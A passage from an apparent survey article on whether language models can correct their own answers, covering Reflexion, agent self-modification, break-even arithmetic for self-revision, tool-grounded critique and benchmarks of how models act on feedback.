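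They then ran the 16 environments again with no memory. The agent solved two on the first attempt that had taken seven and eight attempts with reflections. The other 14 remained unsolved after ten attempts, although the original agent had eventually solved them, so the old and new runs may not be comparable. When a program gave the self-reflection model a list of the exact actions that had produced "Nothing happens", the agent solved three of the 16, including a mug-and-lamp task that it could not solve without memory.

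### Whether feedback on a failure fixes that failure

Some systems use reflections to change the agent itself, by rewriting its code or its standing instructions. If the changed agent scores higher, it is tempting to conclude that it learned from the failure it studied. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, tested this with a simple comparison. When a system picks at random which failure to show, the agent's other failures serve as a control group:

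directedness = repair rate of the failure shown − repair rate of the other failures

A positive number means that the feedback made the change more likely to fix the failure shown than other failures. Zero means that the change fixed that failure no more often than any other.

He first applied this to public records of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents modify the code of coding agents. One model reads the record of a failed task and proposes an improvement, which an agent then carries out. Of 145 modifications, 12 repaired the failure that had prompted them, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. Modifications repaired the failure shown 8.3% of the time and other failures 11.6% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test would probably have detected an advantage of 8 percentage points or more. The system's best scores still rose over time,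 but He's simulations show that making undirected changes and keeping the better results could alone have produced that rise.

This does not show that the diagnoses were wrong. The system prompted for general improvements, and the agent that wrote the code never saw the original failure. A change that fixed every failure equally would also score zero.

He therefore ran a more direct experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model answered 180 reasoning questions, was given one of its failures with the correct answer, and then rewrote its own written instructions. This time the feedback clearly had an effect. The new instructions repaired the failure the model had been given in 51.9% of cases, and its other failures in 27.4%.

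Yet overall accuracy fell by an average of 19 points. The original instructions had produced 143 right answers and 37 wrong ones. The average revision repaired 28% of the wrong answers and broke 31% of the right ones, or about 10 repaired and 44 broken. More than half of the broken answers failed because of their format. The original instructions required short reasoning and a final line beginning "Answer:". Many revisions rewrote that part of the instructions, and the model then ran out of space, used another format or left out the answer line. Revisions that kept that part lost 4.9 points on average, while those that changed it lost 26.0. More lenient scoring recovered about half of the overall loss, so format alone did not explain the rest.

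The results were better when He planted mistakes in the instructions for the model to find. Accuracy rose by 5.4 points on average, because removing one bad rule could fix many answers at once. But the model often misidentified the causes of its errors. One planted rule required counts to be written in words, so the model answered "five" where the answer key had "5". In 12 such cases, the model never identified the rule as the cause. In six of them, it wrote that it had failed to follow the rule, although it had followed it exactly. Two revisions stated the rule more firmly.

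In a second study, He prevented the model from changing the line about the answer format and scored the results on new questions. Revisions now made only 5% to 7% of Qwen3-4B's right answers wrong. Qwen3-4B repaired a failure 20 percentage points more often when it was shown that failure than when it was shown a similar one from the same category. For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the difference was 6.7 points and could have been due to chance. Qwen3-4B's accuracy did not improve with the original instructions, which contained no planted mistakes. Both studies used small models on short tasks, and they differed in several ways besides the protected line. They still give a practical reason to keep fixed requirements outside the text that a loop may rewrite.

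### Separating the critic from the actor

When the same model acts, judges the result and explains the failure, the misunderstanding that caused the mistake can also shape the explanation. When Ozer and colleagues repeated the *Reflexion* experiments, the reflections often restated the faulty reasoning, and new attempts at a program sometimes reproduced the same bug.

In one case, a mistaken reflection led the agent away from a correct task description. The agent had to write a function called "double_the_difference", which, despite its name, should add up the squares of the positive odd whole numbers in a list. After a failed attempt, the self-reflection model wrote, based on the name, that the function should double the difference between the elements. The agent's next attempt followed that reflection and moved further from the requirement.

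The Multi-Agent Reflexion variant replaces the single self-reflection model with several critics and a judge. For factual questions, the critics include a verifier, which checks claims against evidence, and a sceptic, which questions assumptions. For code, they include a senior engineer and a tester. Each critic diagnoses the failure and responds to the others for up to two rounds. The judge then combines their views into one reflection for the actor. The evaluator stays the same, so a wrong answer key still leads to wrong evaluations.

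With GPT-3.5 in every role, the variant raised the number of correct answers on 100 HotPotQA questions from 44 to 47. Its gain on HumanEval was larger, from 76.4% to 82.6%, but it could make three attempts at each problem, while Ozer and colleagues describe their repeat of the original method as using two. The variant also needed about three times as many model calls. They did not test whether the original method would have done as well with that many calls, so the extra computation may account for some of the improvement. Because every critic was the same model, assigning different roles could vary the explanations it proposed but could not supply facts it lacked.

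## Finding errors without outside information

A model that reviews its own answer without a test, a document or an answer key can rely only on the question and its training. The review's effect on accuracy depends on how often it corrects wrong answers, how often it changes right answers to wrong ones, and how accurate the first answers were.

### The break-even point

A round with repair rate r and harm rate h helps when (1 − p)r is greater than ph, where p is the share of answers that were right beforehand. Dividing both sides by h(1 − p) gives the break-even condition:

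r/h > p/(1 − p)

The right-hand side is the number of right answers for each wrong one. At 80% accuracy there are four, so the repair rate must be more than four times the harm rate. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this requirement rises steeply, from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 95%, a harm rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, lowers accuracy even if the model repairs every error.

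Suppose that self-critique repairs 30% of a model's wrong answers (r = 0.30) and spoils 5% of its right ones (h = 0.05). A model that starts at 50% accuracy keeps 47.5 points and gains 15 from repairs, so it rises to 62.5%. A model that starts at 90% keeps 85.5 points and gains only 3, so it falls to 88.5%.

With more rounds, accuracy stops changing when gains equal losses, which happens at

p = r/(r + h)

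In the example, this resting point is 0.30/0.35, or 85.7%. Each round multiplies the distance from it by 1 − r − h, which is 0.65 here. Over three rounds, the weaker model rises from 50% to 62.5%, 70.6% and then 75.9%, while the stronger one falls from 90% to 88.5%, 87.5% and then 86.9%.

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same result and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They measured the rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy in the next few. Accuracy over five rounds followed the prediction closely. They call the level where accuracy settles an upper bound, but that is true only for a model that starts below it.

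The calculation assumes that both rates stay the same from round to round. This is reasonable for a single question if the model sees only its latest answer, because it then has the same task each round. The assumption is less reliable across a set of questions, because early rounds fix the easy errors and leave the hard ones. The rates also differ between models. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's. GPT-3.5's correction rate reached 68% over three rounds, while DeepSeek's levelled off at about 20% after the first round.

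A model can have a positive repair rate without being able to recognise its errors. If it changed its answers to a random fifth of yes-or-no questions, it would repair 20% of its errors and break 20% of its right answers. Repeating this would move accuracy towards 50%. With four options, a random switch away from a wrong answer is right only a third of the time, so accuracy would move towards 25%.

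### The 2023 tests on reasoning

Huang and colleagues ran the best-known test of unaided self-correction. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its prompt, for up to two rounds. The test used grade-school mathematics problems, multiple-choice common-sense questions and HotPotQA, this time without a search tool. In a second version, a program compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the loop as soon as the answer was right. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

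| Model | Task | First answer | One round | Two rounds | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotPotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4 | Mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotPotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
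| GPT-4-Turbo | Mathematics | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | Not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Common sense | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | Not tested |
| Llama-2-70B | Mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | Not tested |
| Llama-2-70B | Common sense | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | Not tested |

After two rounds of self-correction without outside information, accuracy was lower in all ten cases. With the answer key, it rose in all six cases, which explains the gains that earlier papers reported on the same tasks. The key keeps the model from changing correct answers, so the harm rate is zero and repeated rounds would bring accuracy toward 100% for any model that can fix some of its errors. On multiple-choice questions, learning that an answer is wrong also rules out one option.

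Some of the drops in accuracy are small. Most models answered only 200 questions per task, or 100 for HotPotQA, so GPT-4-Turbo's final losses amount to two or three questions. Those losses also depended on the wording of the review prompt. When GPT-4-Turbo was told to verify its answer and explain, instead of to report any serious problems, it finished within half a point of its starting accuracy on both tasks. GPT-3.5's drop on common-sense questions is far too large to be chance. Huang and colleagues attribute it to wrong options that look relevant, combined with a prompt that makes the model more likely to pick a different answer.

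The totals also don't show how many right answers the model broke or how many errors it repaired. In mathematics, GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of revision. Reitich calculates that it could have broken as few as 8 right answers and repaired none, or broken 17 and repaired all 9 of its errors. Telling these cases apart requires a record of each answer before and after revision.

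### What a fair test requires

Kamoi and colleagues split the question of whether models can self-correct into three, because each requires a different comparison.

The first question is whether a model can improve its own best answer without help. A fair test cannot use the answer key, and the first prompt must be as informative as the revision prompt. The second is whether the model can improve that answer with outside information. The first attempt should have the same resources wherever possible. A system that searches the web only while revising could have searched before answering, so its gain may come from the search. Running code is different, because the model must write a draft before it can run it. The third question is whether revision works better than other uses of the same computation, such as voting among several independent answers. Kamoi and colleagues also recommend measuring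 the quality of the critiques directly, not just the final score.

By these standards, they found no major study up to 2024 in which a prompted model improved its answers to general tasks using only its own feedback. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering. If a model lists politicians born in New York, for example, it can check the names one at a time.

### People and models revising the same answers

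In July 2026, Tao and colleagues compared how humans and models revise answers. The reviser first answered a question, then could keep or change the answer. Besides the film ratings, the tasks included 250 questions about the timing of events and 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, in which the reviser had to choose the explanation that best matched a given answer.

On the mathematics questions, the average human score rose from 83.0% to 88.0%. The scores of the five main models, Llama-3.1-405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 percentage points. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but two later models did not improve either. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

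Part of the models' loss on the film ratings came from the prompt. It described the earlier answer as "another annotator's", asked the reviser to agree or disagree, and warned against copying the explanation. When a neutral prompt asked for a change only if the model found a specific error, the models revised much less often, and the loss shrank but did not disappear.

Tao and colleagues also compared revision with answering the question again, over ten runs of each. They write that revision never produced a statistically significant gain, but in their results Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored significantly higher on the timing questions when it revised (54.8%) than when it started afresh (53.0%).

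On the mathematics questions, the models revised wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect their mistakes. That may still not be enough to improve accuracy. At 80% accuracy, the repair rate must be four times the harm rate for accuracy to stay the same. If the model picks at random among the three other options when it revises an answer, only a third of its changes to wrong answers correct them, so it must revise wrong answers 12 times as often as right ones.

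To test correction separately from detection, the experimenters told each model whether its first answer was right, without giving the correct option. Choosing randomly among the three remaining options would fix 33% of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, GPT-4o matched chance, and the other two models fixed about 17%. Much of the benefit of this feedback came from the models keeping their right answers, which they now did at least 97% of the time.

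### Whether rereading adds information

Tao and colleagues explain these results with an argument from information theory. The model produced its first answer from the question, so the answer carries no evidence about the truth that the question and the model did not already contain. In symbols, if Y is the correct answer, X the question and A the model's first answer, then

I(Y; A | X) = 0

That is, for someone who already has X, learning A removes no uncertainty about Y. They conclude that revision without outside information cannot bring a model closer to the right answer, and that "reflection" is a second generation influenced by the first.

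The equation is right, but the conclusion follows only for a reasoner that has already worked out everything the question implies. For example, the number 8,051 completely determines its two prime factors, but finding 83 and 97 still takes work. If the first attempt is 83 and 93, multiplying them gives 7,719, which reveals the error using only what the question already implied.

The human results support the same conclusion. The people who revised their own answers also received no new information, yet they improved, so the difference between people and models in this study must lie in how they used the second pass. Tao and colleagues measure "information gain", but they acknowledge that on questions with fixed options this restates the change in the probability of the correct answer, so it adds no evidence beyond the accuracy scores.

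A task that is hard to solve but easy to check can test the argument directly. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses Boolean satisfiability, in which the solver must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Finding such a setting can take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass through the clauses. Each model revised its first answer without tools or hints. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek V3.1, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Haiku did not change any right answers to wrong ones. These large, consistent gains contradict the claim that unaided revision cannot work.

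On other tasks, the same models gained less. Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose from 84.0% to 85.1% on difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, and Haiku fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. In the word game Codenames, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score dropped. Across a broader set of reasoning tasks, gains were larger on tasks that two other models had rated as easy to verify or as requiring heavy reasoning.

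### Reconsidering, refining and resampling

Small models can gain from a second pass even in ordinary mathematics. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from 2024, solve 500 competition-style problems. They then ran the model again with an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. A second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain, because starting again without the cue would leave average accuracy unchanged.

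Across 320,000 pairs of answers, the second pass repaired 50,574 wrong answers and broke 23,500 right ones, which was 23% of each group. Accuracy rose because two-thirds of the model's first answers were wrong. At the same rates, a model that was right more than about half the time would lose accuracy. On cryptic crosswords, the second pass repaired 5,380 answers and broke 5,004, a gain of less than half a percentage point.

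A second pass also uses computation that could have produced independent answers. In an earlier comparison, Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate grade-school mathematics problems by responding to one another's solutions. Two rounds of debate, which took nine responses, reached 83.0% accuracy, while a vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Voting also did better than reflection in Mirzaei's experiments with small models, which matched the number of tokens.

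Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, reached the opposite conclusion in August 2026 by combining the two methods. Their system wrote eight independent solutions, took each through four rounds of further reasoning, critique and correction, and then held a vote. On MATH-500, the same set of 500 problems, this beat a plain vote among eight solutions with all four of the small open models they tested:

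| Model | Vote among 8 | Refine 8, then vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.4 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8 | 56.2 |
| Ministral 8B | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.0 | 81.6 |

Voting probably helps because the errors that revision introduces are scattered across the solutions. If a rewrite makes one of the eight solutions wrong, the other seven can outvote it, a protection that a single-draft loop lacks.

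But refinement used more computation than the plain vote, although both began with the same number of solutions. It took three model calls per solution in each round, for a total of 104 calls, while the plain vote took 8. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They also found that extra samples tend to repeat the same few lines of reasoning, which suggests that a vote among 104 solutions might gain little, but they did not test this. Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 55.6% without the critique, so most of its gain came from continuing and rewriting the solutions.

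More rounds did not reliably help. With eight solutions from Ministral on a smaller competition set, accuracy was 45.0% after two rounds, 42.5% after four and 40.0% after five. That set seems to contain only about 40 problems, so these differences could be due to chance.

### Second thoughts inside a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working, called a trace, before they answer. They often reach a result partway through and then keep checking it, which is a form of unaided self-correction within a single response. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models released in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B. They used another model to find every point where a trace reached a candidate answer, and treated the text between consecutive candidates as a reflection.

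More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. This share includes reflections that followed a right answer, so it understates how often reflection repaired a wrong one. The text after the first candidate answer used between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The method does not count corrections a model makes before its first candidate answer, and these may matter more. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking would have been more useful. Kang and colleagues cut reflections short, which reduced token use by 24.5% and accuracy by up to 2.9 points.

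d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for a rarer event, in which a model abandons its approach midway and tries another. Such shifts appeared in about 6% of their traces. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 14% of the traces with a shift and 33% of those without one. Models may change course more often on problems they find difficult, but the shifts were still associated with lower accuracy when the comparison stayed within the same problem. A spontaneous change of course may simply be a sign that the first attempt was going badly, whereas the added cue made the model reconsider every answer.

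### Why the results differ

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models on three tasks. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on grade-school mathematics, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. The next table combines some of these results with others from this section. Its rates are calculated from the published counts. If a model's initial accuracy were above the break-even value, r/(r + h), revision at the same rates would lower it.

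| Model and year | Task | Right at first | Repair rate | Harm rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2024 | Grade-school mathematics | 17% | 35% | 19% | 65% | +25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 2024 | Yes-or-no questions | 89% | 35% | 5% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 2025 | Grade-school mathematics | 92% | 27% | 3% | 91% | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2024 | MATH-500 | 32% | 23% | 23% | 51% | +8.4 |
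| Claude Haiku 4.5, 2025 | Satisfiability | 76% | 74% | 0% | 100% | +18.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 2025 | Expert-level multiple choice | 11% | 12% | 77% | 14% | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 2025 | Multiple-choice reasoning | 84% | 25% | 3% | 88% | +1.1 |

Starting accuracy explains much of the disagreement. The two Llama models repaired the same share of their errors, and the larger one had a much lower harm rate, yet only the smaller one, which started at 17%, gained. That starting accuracy is suspiciously low, since Bilal and colleagues measured 46% for Llama 3.1 8B on the much harder MATH-500 problems. A poor first prompt or a failure to extract the answers could account for much of the 25-point gain, a problem Kamoi and colleagues warned about.

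Accuracy can also rise because the model guesses again rather than correcting its first answer. On the expert-level questions, Haiku's second answer was right 12% of the time when its first was wrong and 23% of the time when its first was right. The second answer depended so little on the first that it looks more like a new guess than a correction. On satisfiability problems, by contrast, Haiku kept every right answer and corrected three-quarters of the wrong ones, because it could check each answer against the formula.

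The studies also compared revision with different baselines. Stav and colleagues used a single answer, Tao and colleagues used answering again, and Huang and colleagues used a vote among an equal number of answers. A method that does better than a single answer can still do no better than a vote.

The instructions also matter. When Zhang gave 11 models five differently worded revision prompts for the yes-or-no questions, average accuracy fell with all five. It fell least with neutral wording, while prompts that pressed the model to change its answer added more errors than corrections. In another case, the program kept the first answer unless the model's reply contained an explicit request to change it. The review then corrected none of OLMo-3-7B's wrong answers and changed none of its 533 right ones to wrong.

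Revising only the answers that need it would be better. Zhang trained small classifiers to pick them out from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was in the right format. For Qwen2.5-7B on the yes-or-no questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on cause and correlation, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while selective revision left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every test was independent of the tuning data. Even when Zhang chose among never revising, always revising and revising selectively for each model and task, the chosen policy did worse than the first answers in 10 of the 82 cases.

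## Outside feedback and how well models act on it

Outside feedback can give a model information it lacks. A search result may supply a fact the model never learned, and a checklist may specify what the requester wants. Running a test also helps because, although the program and test together determine whether the test passes, a model often can't work out the outcome by reading the code. That is why tests could help in *Reflexion* even though the model had written them itself.

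Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement and found that almost every new system for revising text or reasoning bases its critique on an outside source such as code execution, a search or a solver. How much this feedback helps depends on what it covers and whether the model can act on it.

### Critiques that draw on tools

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) built an early loop of this kind. The model answers a factual question from memory, then writes a search query. A program fetches the top Google result and adds up to 400 characters from that page to the prompt. The model comments on whether its answer is plausible and true, then writes a new one. For a maths problem, the model writes a short Python program, and the feedback is the program's result or error message. The loop allows three corrections for factual questions and four for maths, and ends early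 if the answer stops changing.

The gains shrank when the model had to supply its own evidence instead of using the search tool. On three sets of factual questions, ChatGPT's average score for word overlap with the correct answer rose from 62.1 to 69.8 with search, but only to 64.4 without it. An older OpenAI model gained 5.6 points with search and nothing without it. A version of ChatGPT that searched while working out its first answer, rather than afterward, averaged only 61.6.

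The interpreter made less difference. Across three sets of maths problems, ChatGPT gained 7.0 points with it and 5.5 points without it. An interpreter shows what a program computes but not whether the program does the right calculation for the problem. A program that adds two numbers it should multiply runs without an error and returns a wrong answer.

The loop also reduced offensive text when Perspective API, a scoring service, provided the feedback. The share of prompts for which ChatGPT wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 19.2% to 4.0%. When ChatGPT scored its own text instead, the share rose to 22.3%. Perspective API also provided the final measurement, so the fall partly reflects how well ChatGPT learned to satisfy that scorer.

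*FinLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a loop in which only part of the feedback came from outside the model. Models answered questions comparing two companies' quarterly reports, cited the paragraphs they used, and wrote Python code for their calculations. A program ran the code, and the model then critiqued its whole answer with the results in view. GPT-4o graded the answers from 3 to 15. On the development questions, the loop changed the grades of the six larger models by no more than 0.2 points. The improvement came in the code, where the models had execution results to work from. The share of code that ran successfully rose for all six, from 20.1% to 27.3% for Llama-3.3-70B.

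Long and colleagues also compared sources of feedback for three small Llama models. Feedback from the model itself lowered the grade for all three.

| Model | No loop | Its own feedback | Another model's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

The 8B model's outside critic was the same size but trained on financial data. The 3B and 1B models received feedback from Llama-3.3-70B, which helped only the 3B model. The gains are small, and the 1B model's grades are lower in the main results (4.5 without the loop and 3.8 with it), though the direction is the same. A very small model may be unable to carry out the advice it receives.

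### Knowing what to fix

*RefineBench* separates finding a fault from fixing it. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 domains and include bar exam questions, humanities essays and mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets every item. In the guided version, the model received the checklist items its last answer had failed. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

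| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, unguided | Fifth turn, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| o3-mini | 19.5 | 18.7 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |

Unguided revision changed the pass rate by −2.5 to +2.6 points across the models tested. Law was a partial exception, with Claude Opus 4.1 gaining 7.8 points without help. GPT-5 started 8 points ahead of o3-mini but finished 19 points behind it, which suggests that writing a good first answer and using feedback well are different skills.

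In a further test, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro received the full checklist before revising but were not told which items they had failed. Their pass rates reached 48.2% and 75.8%, closing about two-thirds of the gap between unguided and guided revision. Both models could therefore make many of the necessary changes once they had the criteria. The rest of the gap suggests that they still had trouble telling which criteria their answers failed.

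*RefineBench* presents this as evidence that models struggle to identify what needs fixing, but part of the problem may be that they lacked information. Most of the checklists came from reference answers, so an item could require a point missing from the question or give away part of the solution. The models also wrote their first answers without the checklist, and most of the gain came in the first revision. Putting the criteria in the first prompt might have achieved much of the same improvement without a loop, as with the missing keyword instruction in Self-Refine.

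When the feedback covered only half of the checklist, models fixed most of the items in that half but made little progress on the rest. A refinement loop is therefore unlikely to fix a fault that is missing from the feedback.

Unguided revision can also make answers worse with little change in the pass rate. The published figures for DeepSeek-R1 imply that its third answers failed about 43% of the checklist items that its second answers had met. Its pass rate barely changed, so if those figures are right, most of the newly failed items must have been in answers that were already failing.

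### Correct feedback that a model does not use

In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 mini acted as the critic. After each wrong answer, it received the correct answer, and the full solution if there was one, then explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The solver tried again with all its earlier attempts and feedback in the prompt, up to ten times. It retried only wrong answers, so accuracy could not fall.

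Explanations helped far more than a message that the answer was wrong. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, Llama-4-Maverick solved 73.3% with explanations and 46.7% without them. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below the accuracy they would have reached on AIME if they had fully used the sound feedback, and 3 to 8 points below it on graduate-level science questions. On multiple-choice questions, models often went back to the same one or two options after learning that those options were wrong.

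Jiang and colleagues then had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved. Depending on the task and version, o4-mini attributed between 62.8% and 100% of these failures to the solver not using feedback that was clear and accurate. Human annotators agreed with its labels 96% of the time. The 100% figures for AIME come from only a handful of unsolved problems.

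The researchers call this "feedback resistance", but the label also covers inability, since a model may correctly understand that a step is wrong and still lack the skill to redo it. They found no clear link between the problem and the model's confidence, the number of reasoning steps or how familiar the subject was. Different models also got stuck on different questions. As one remedy, they generated 25 answers, discarded any that the model had already tried, and picked one of the rest at random. This raised accuracy, but not to the level that full use of the feedback would have reached.

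### Exact feedback on simple requirements

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses requirements that an ordinary program can check completely. After each draft, the program reports every remaining violation and determines whether the draft succeeds. Any failure must therefore come from the revision, not from vague or mistaken feedback.

In the length task, a text must have an exact number of words, between 10 and 500, and keep three to five specified words or phrases. The feedback gives the current and target word counts, how many words to add or delete, and any required phrases that are missing. In the word task, certain words must appear in the text, often in a particular position or at the end of a particular sentence. The sentence task fixes the number of sentences and either bans some words or limits the length of each sentence.

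Nineteen models attempted 480 cases of each task, with up to eight revisions per case. Average success rates across the three tasks ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows success rates for eight of the models.

| Model | Length, first draft | Length, 1 revision | Length, 4 revisions | Length, 8 revisions | Words, 8 revisions | Sentences, 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
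| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 96.0 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 90.6 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 25.1 | 77.0 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 56.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8 | 6.3 | 41.1 | 70.1 | 54.8 | 97.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 8.4 | 26.3 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 5.2 | 14.0 | 15.6 | 43.3 | 70.6 |
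| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 |

The two best models succeeded in nearly every case after several rounds of revision. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about three of its 1,440 cases, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded on about 99% of each task. Stopping after one round would have missed most of the benefit. At that point, both models still failed the length task more than half the time, even though the prompt gave the exact number of words to add or delete.

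The length task also shows how a loop can protect required items. If a rewrite drops a required phrase, the next report lists it, and the model can try again to include it. But the program checks only the word count and those phrases, so a text could pass even if a rewrite padded it or changed its meaning.

Better first drafts do not explain the differences between models. Jiang and colleagues tested this by giving different models the same drafts for 240 length cases. Starting from drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 84.6% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 15.8%. Starting from drafts by Llama, Llama succeeded in 76.2% and Qwen in 17.1%. Llama did better with drafts from each of the three other models tested than with its own, so its advantage must lie in how it revises.

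### Under- and overshooting

The length task makes it possible to compare the edit a model makes with the edit it was asked to make. If W is the number of words in the draft and N is the target, the error is

d = W − N

If a draft is d words over its target and a revision changes the word count by a, the new error is d + a, so only a = −d gives the right length. Suppose a draft has 212 words, the target is 200, and the model receives feedback to delete 12 words. If the model deletes 5, the draft is still 7 words too long, and if it deletes 20, the draft is 8 words too short.

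To measure this, the experimenters kept a draft fixed, varied the target length, and recorded the change after one revision. Each model showed a distinct pattern, which also appeared on a second set of texts. Qwen3 32B sometimes deleted too much when asked to shorten a text but added too little when asked to lengthen one. For requests ranging from deleting 10 words to adding 20, Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change was zero. Larger Qwen3 models were not consistently more accurate.

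The median edits of Gemma 2 9B were fairly close to the requested changes in both directions, but it succeeded on only 29.6% of the length cases. The task allows no margin, and many individual edits can miss by a few words even when the median is right.

### Loops that return to earlier drafts

Failed loops had usually produced the same complete draft more than once. This happened in 84.8% of failed length cases, 78.7% of failed word cases and 90.2% of failed sentence cases. In more than half of the failed length cases, the last three drafts were identical, even though the feedback still listed a violation. Other loops alternated between a few drafts, for example by adding words in one round and deleting them in the next.

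More revisions rarely fixed these failures. Jiang and colleagues continued 144 failed cases, chosen from six models, to as many as 32 revisions. Only 12 succeeded, 10 of them with Llama 3.1 8B. In another 19, the conversation exceeded the model's context window. In the length task, cases with more repetition in the first four revisions were much less likely to succeed in the next four, after adjusting for the remaining error and other differences. Repetition may not cause the failures, but a program can detect an identical draft immediately and then stop or try another method.

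One such method is to clear the history. A long record of failed drafts, like the one in Self-Refine's rewriting prompt, might encourage the model to copy them. To test this, the experimenters took loops that had begun to repeat themselves and removed everything except the task, the current draft and its feedback. On the length task, this made the next draft 42 percentage points more likely to be new for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 points more likely for GLM-4 9B. The models still had to make the right edit, and final success rose much less, by 10.8 points to 21.7% for Llama and by 5.0 points to 8.3% for GLM-4. With other models and tasks, clearing the history sometimes made repetition more common.

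### Short and detailed feedback

The same criticism can also have different effects depending on how detailed it is. Liu, Tomori and colleagues tested this in *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), using translations of sentences from the British and German parliaments. Seven open models, with roughly 7 to 27 billion parameters, translated in six directions between English, German, Spanish and Chinese. An evaluator model, sometimes the translator itself, scored each translation and commented on it. Another model then rewrote the comment in short and detailed versions, both meant to keep the same score, main issue and recommendation.

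In one example, the German sentence meant that heart disease causes more deaths than everything else combined, but the translation read "more than any other single factor". The short feedback gave the score, identified the two mistranslated phrases and asked the translator to revise them. The detailed feedback also described what the translation got right, explained each error at length and justified the score.

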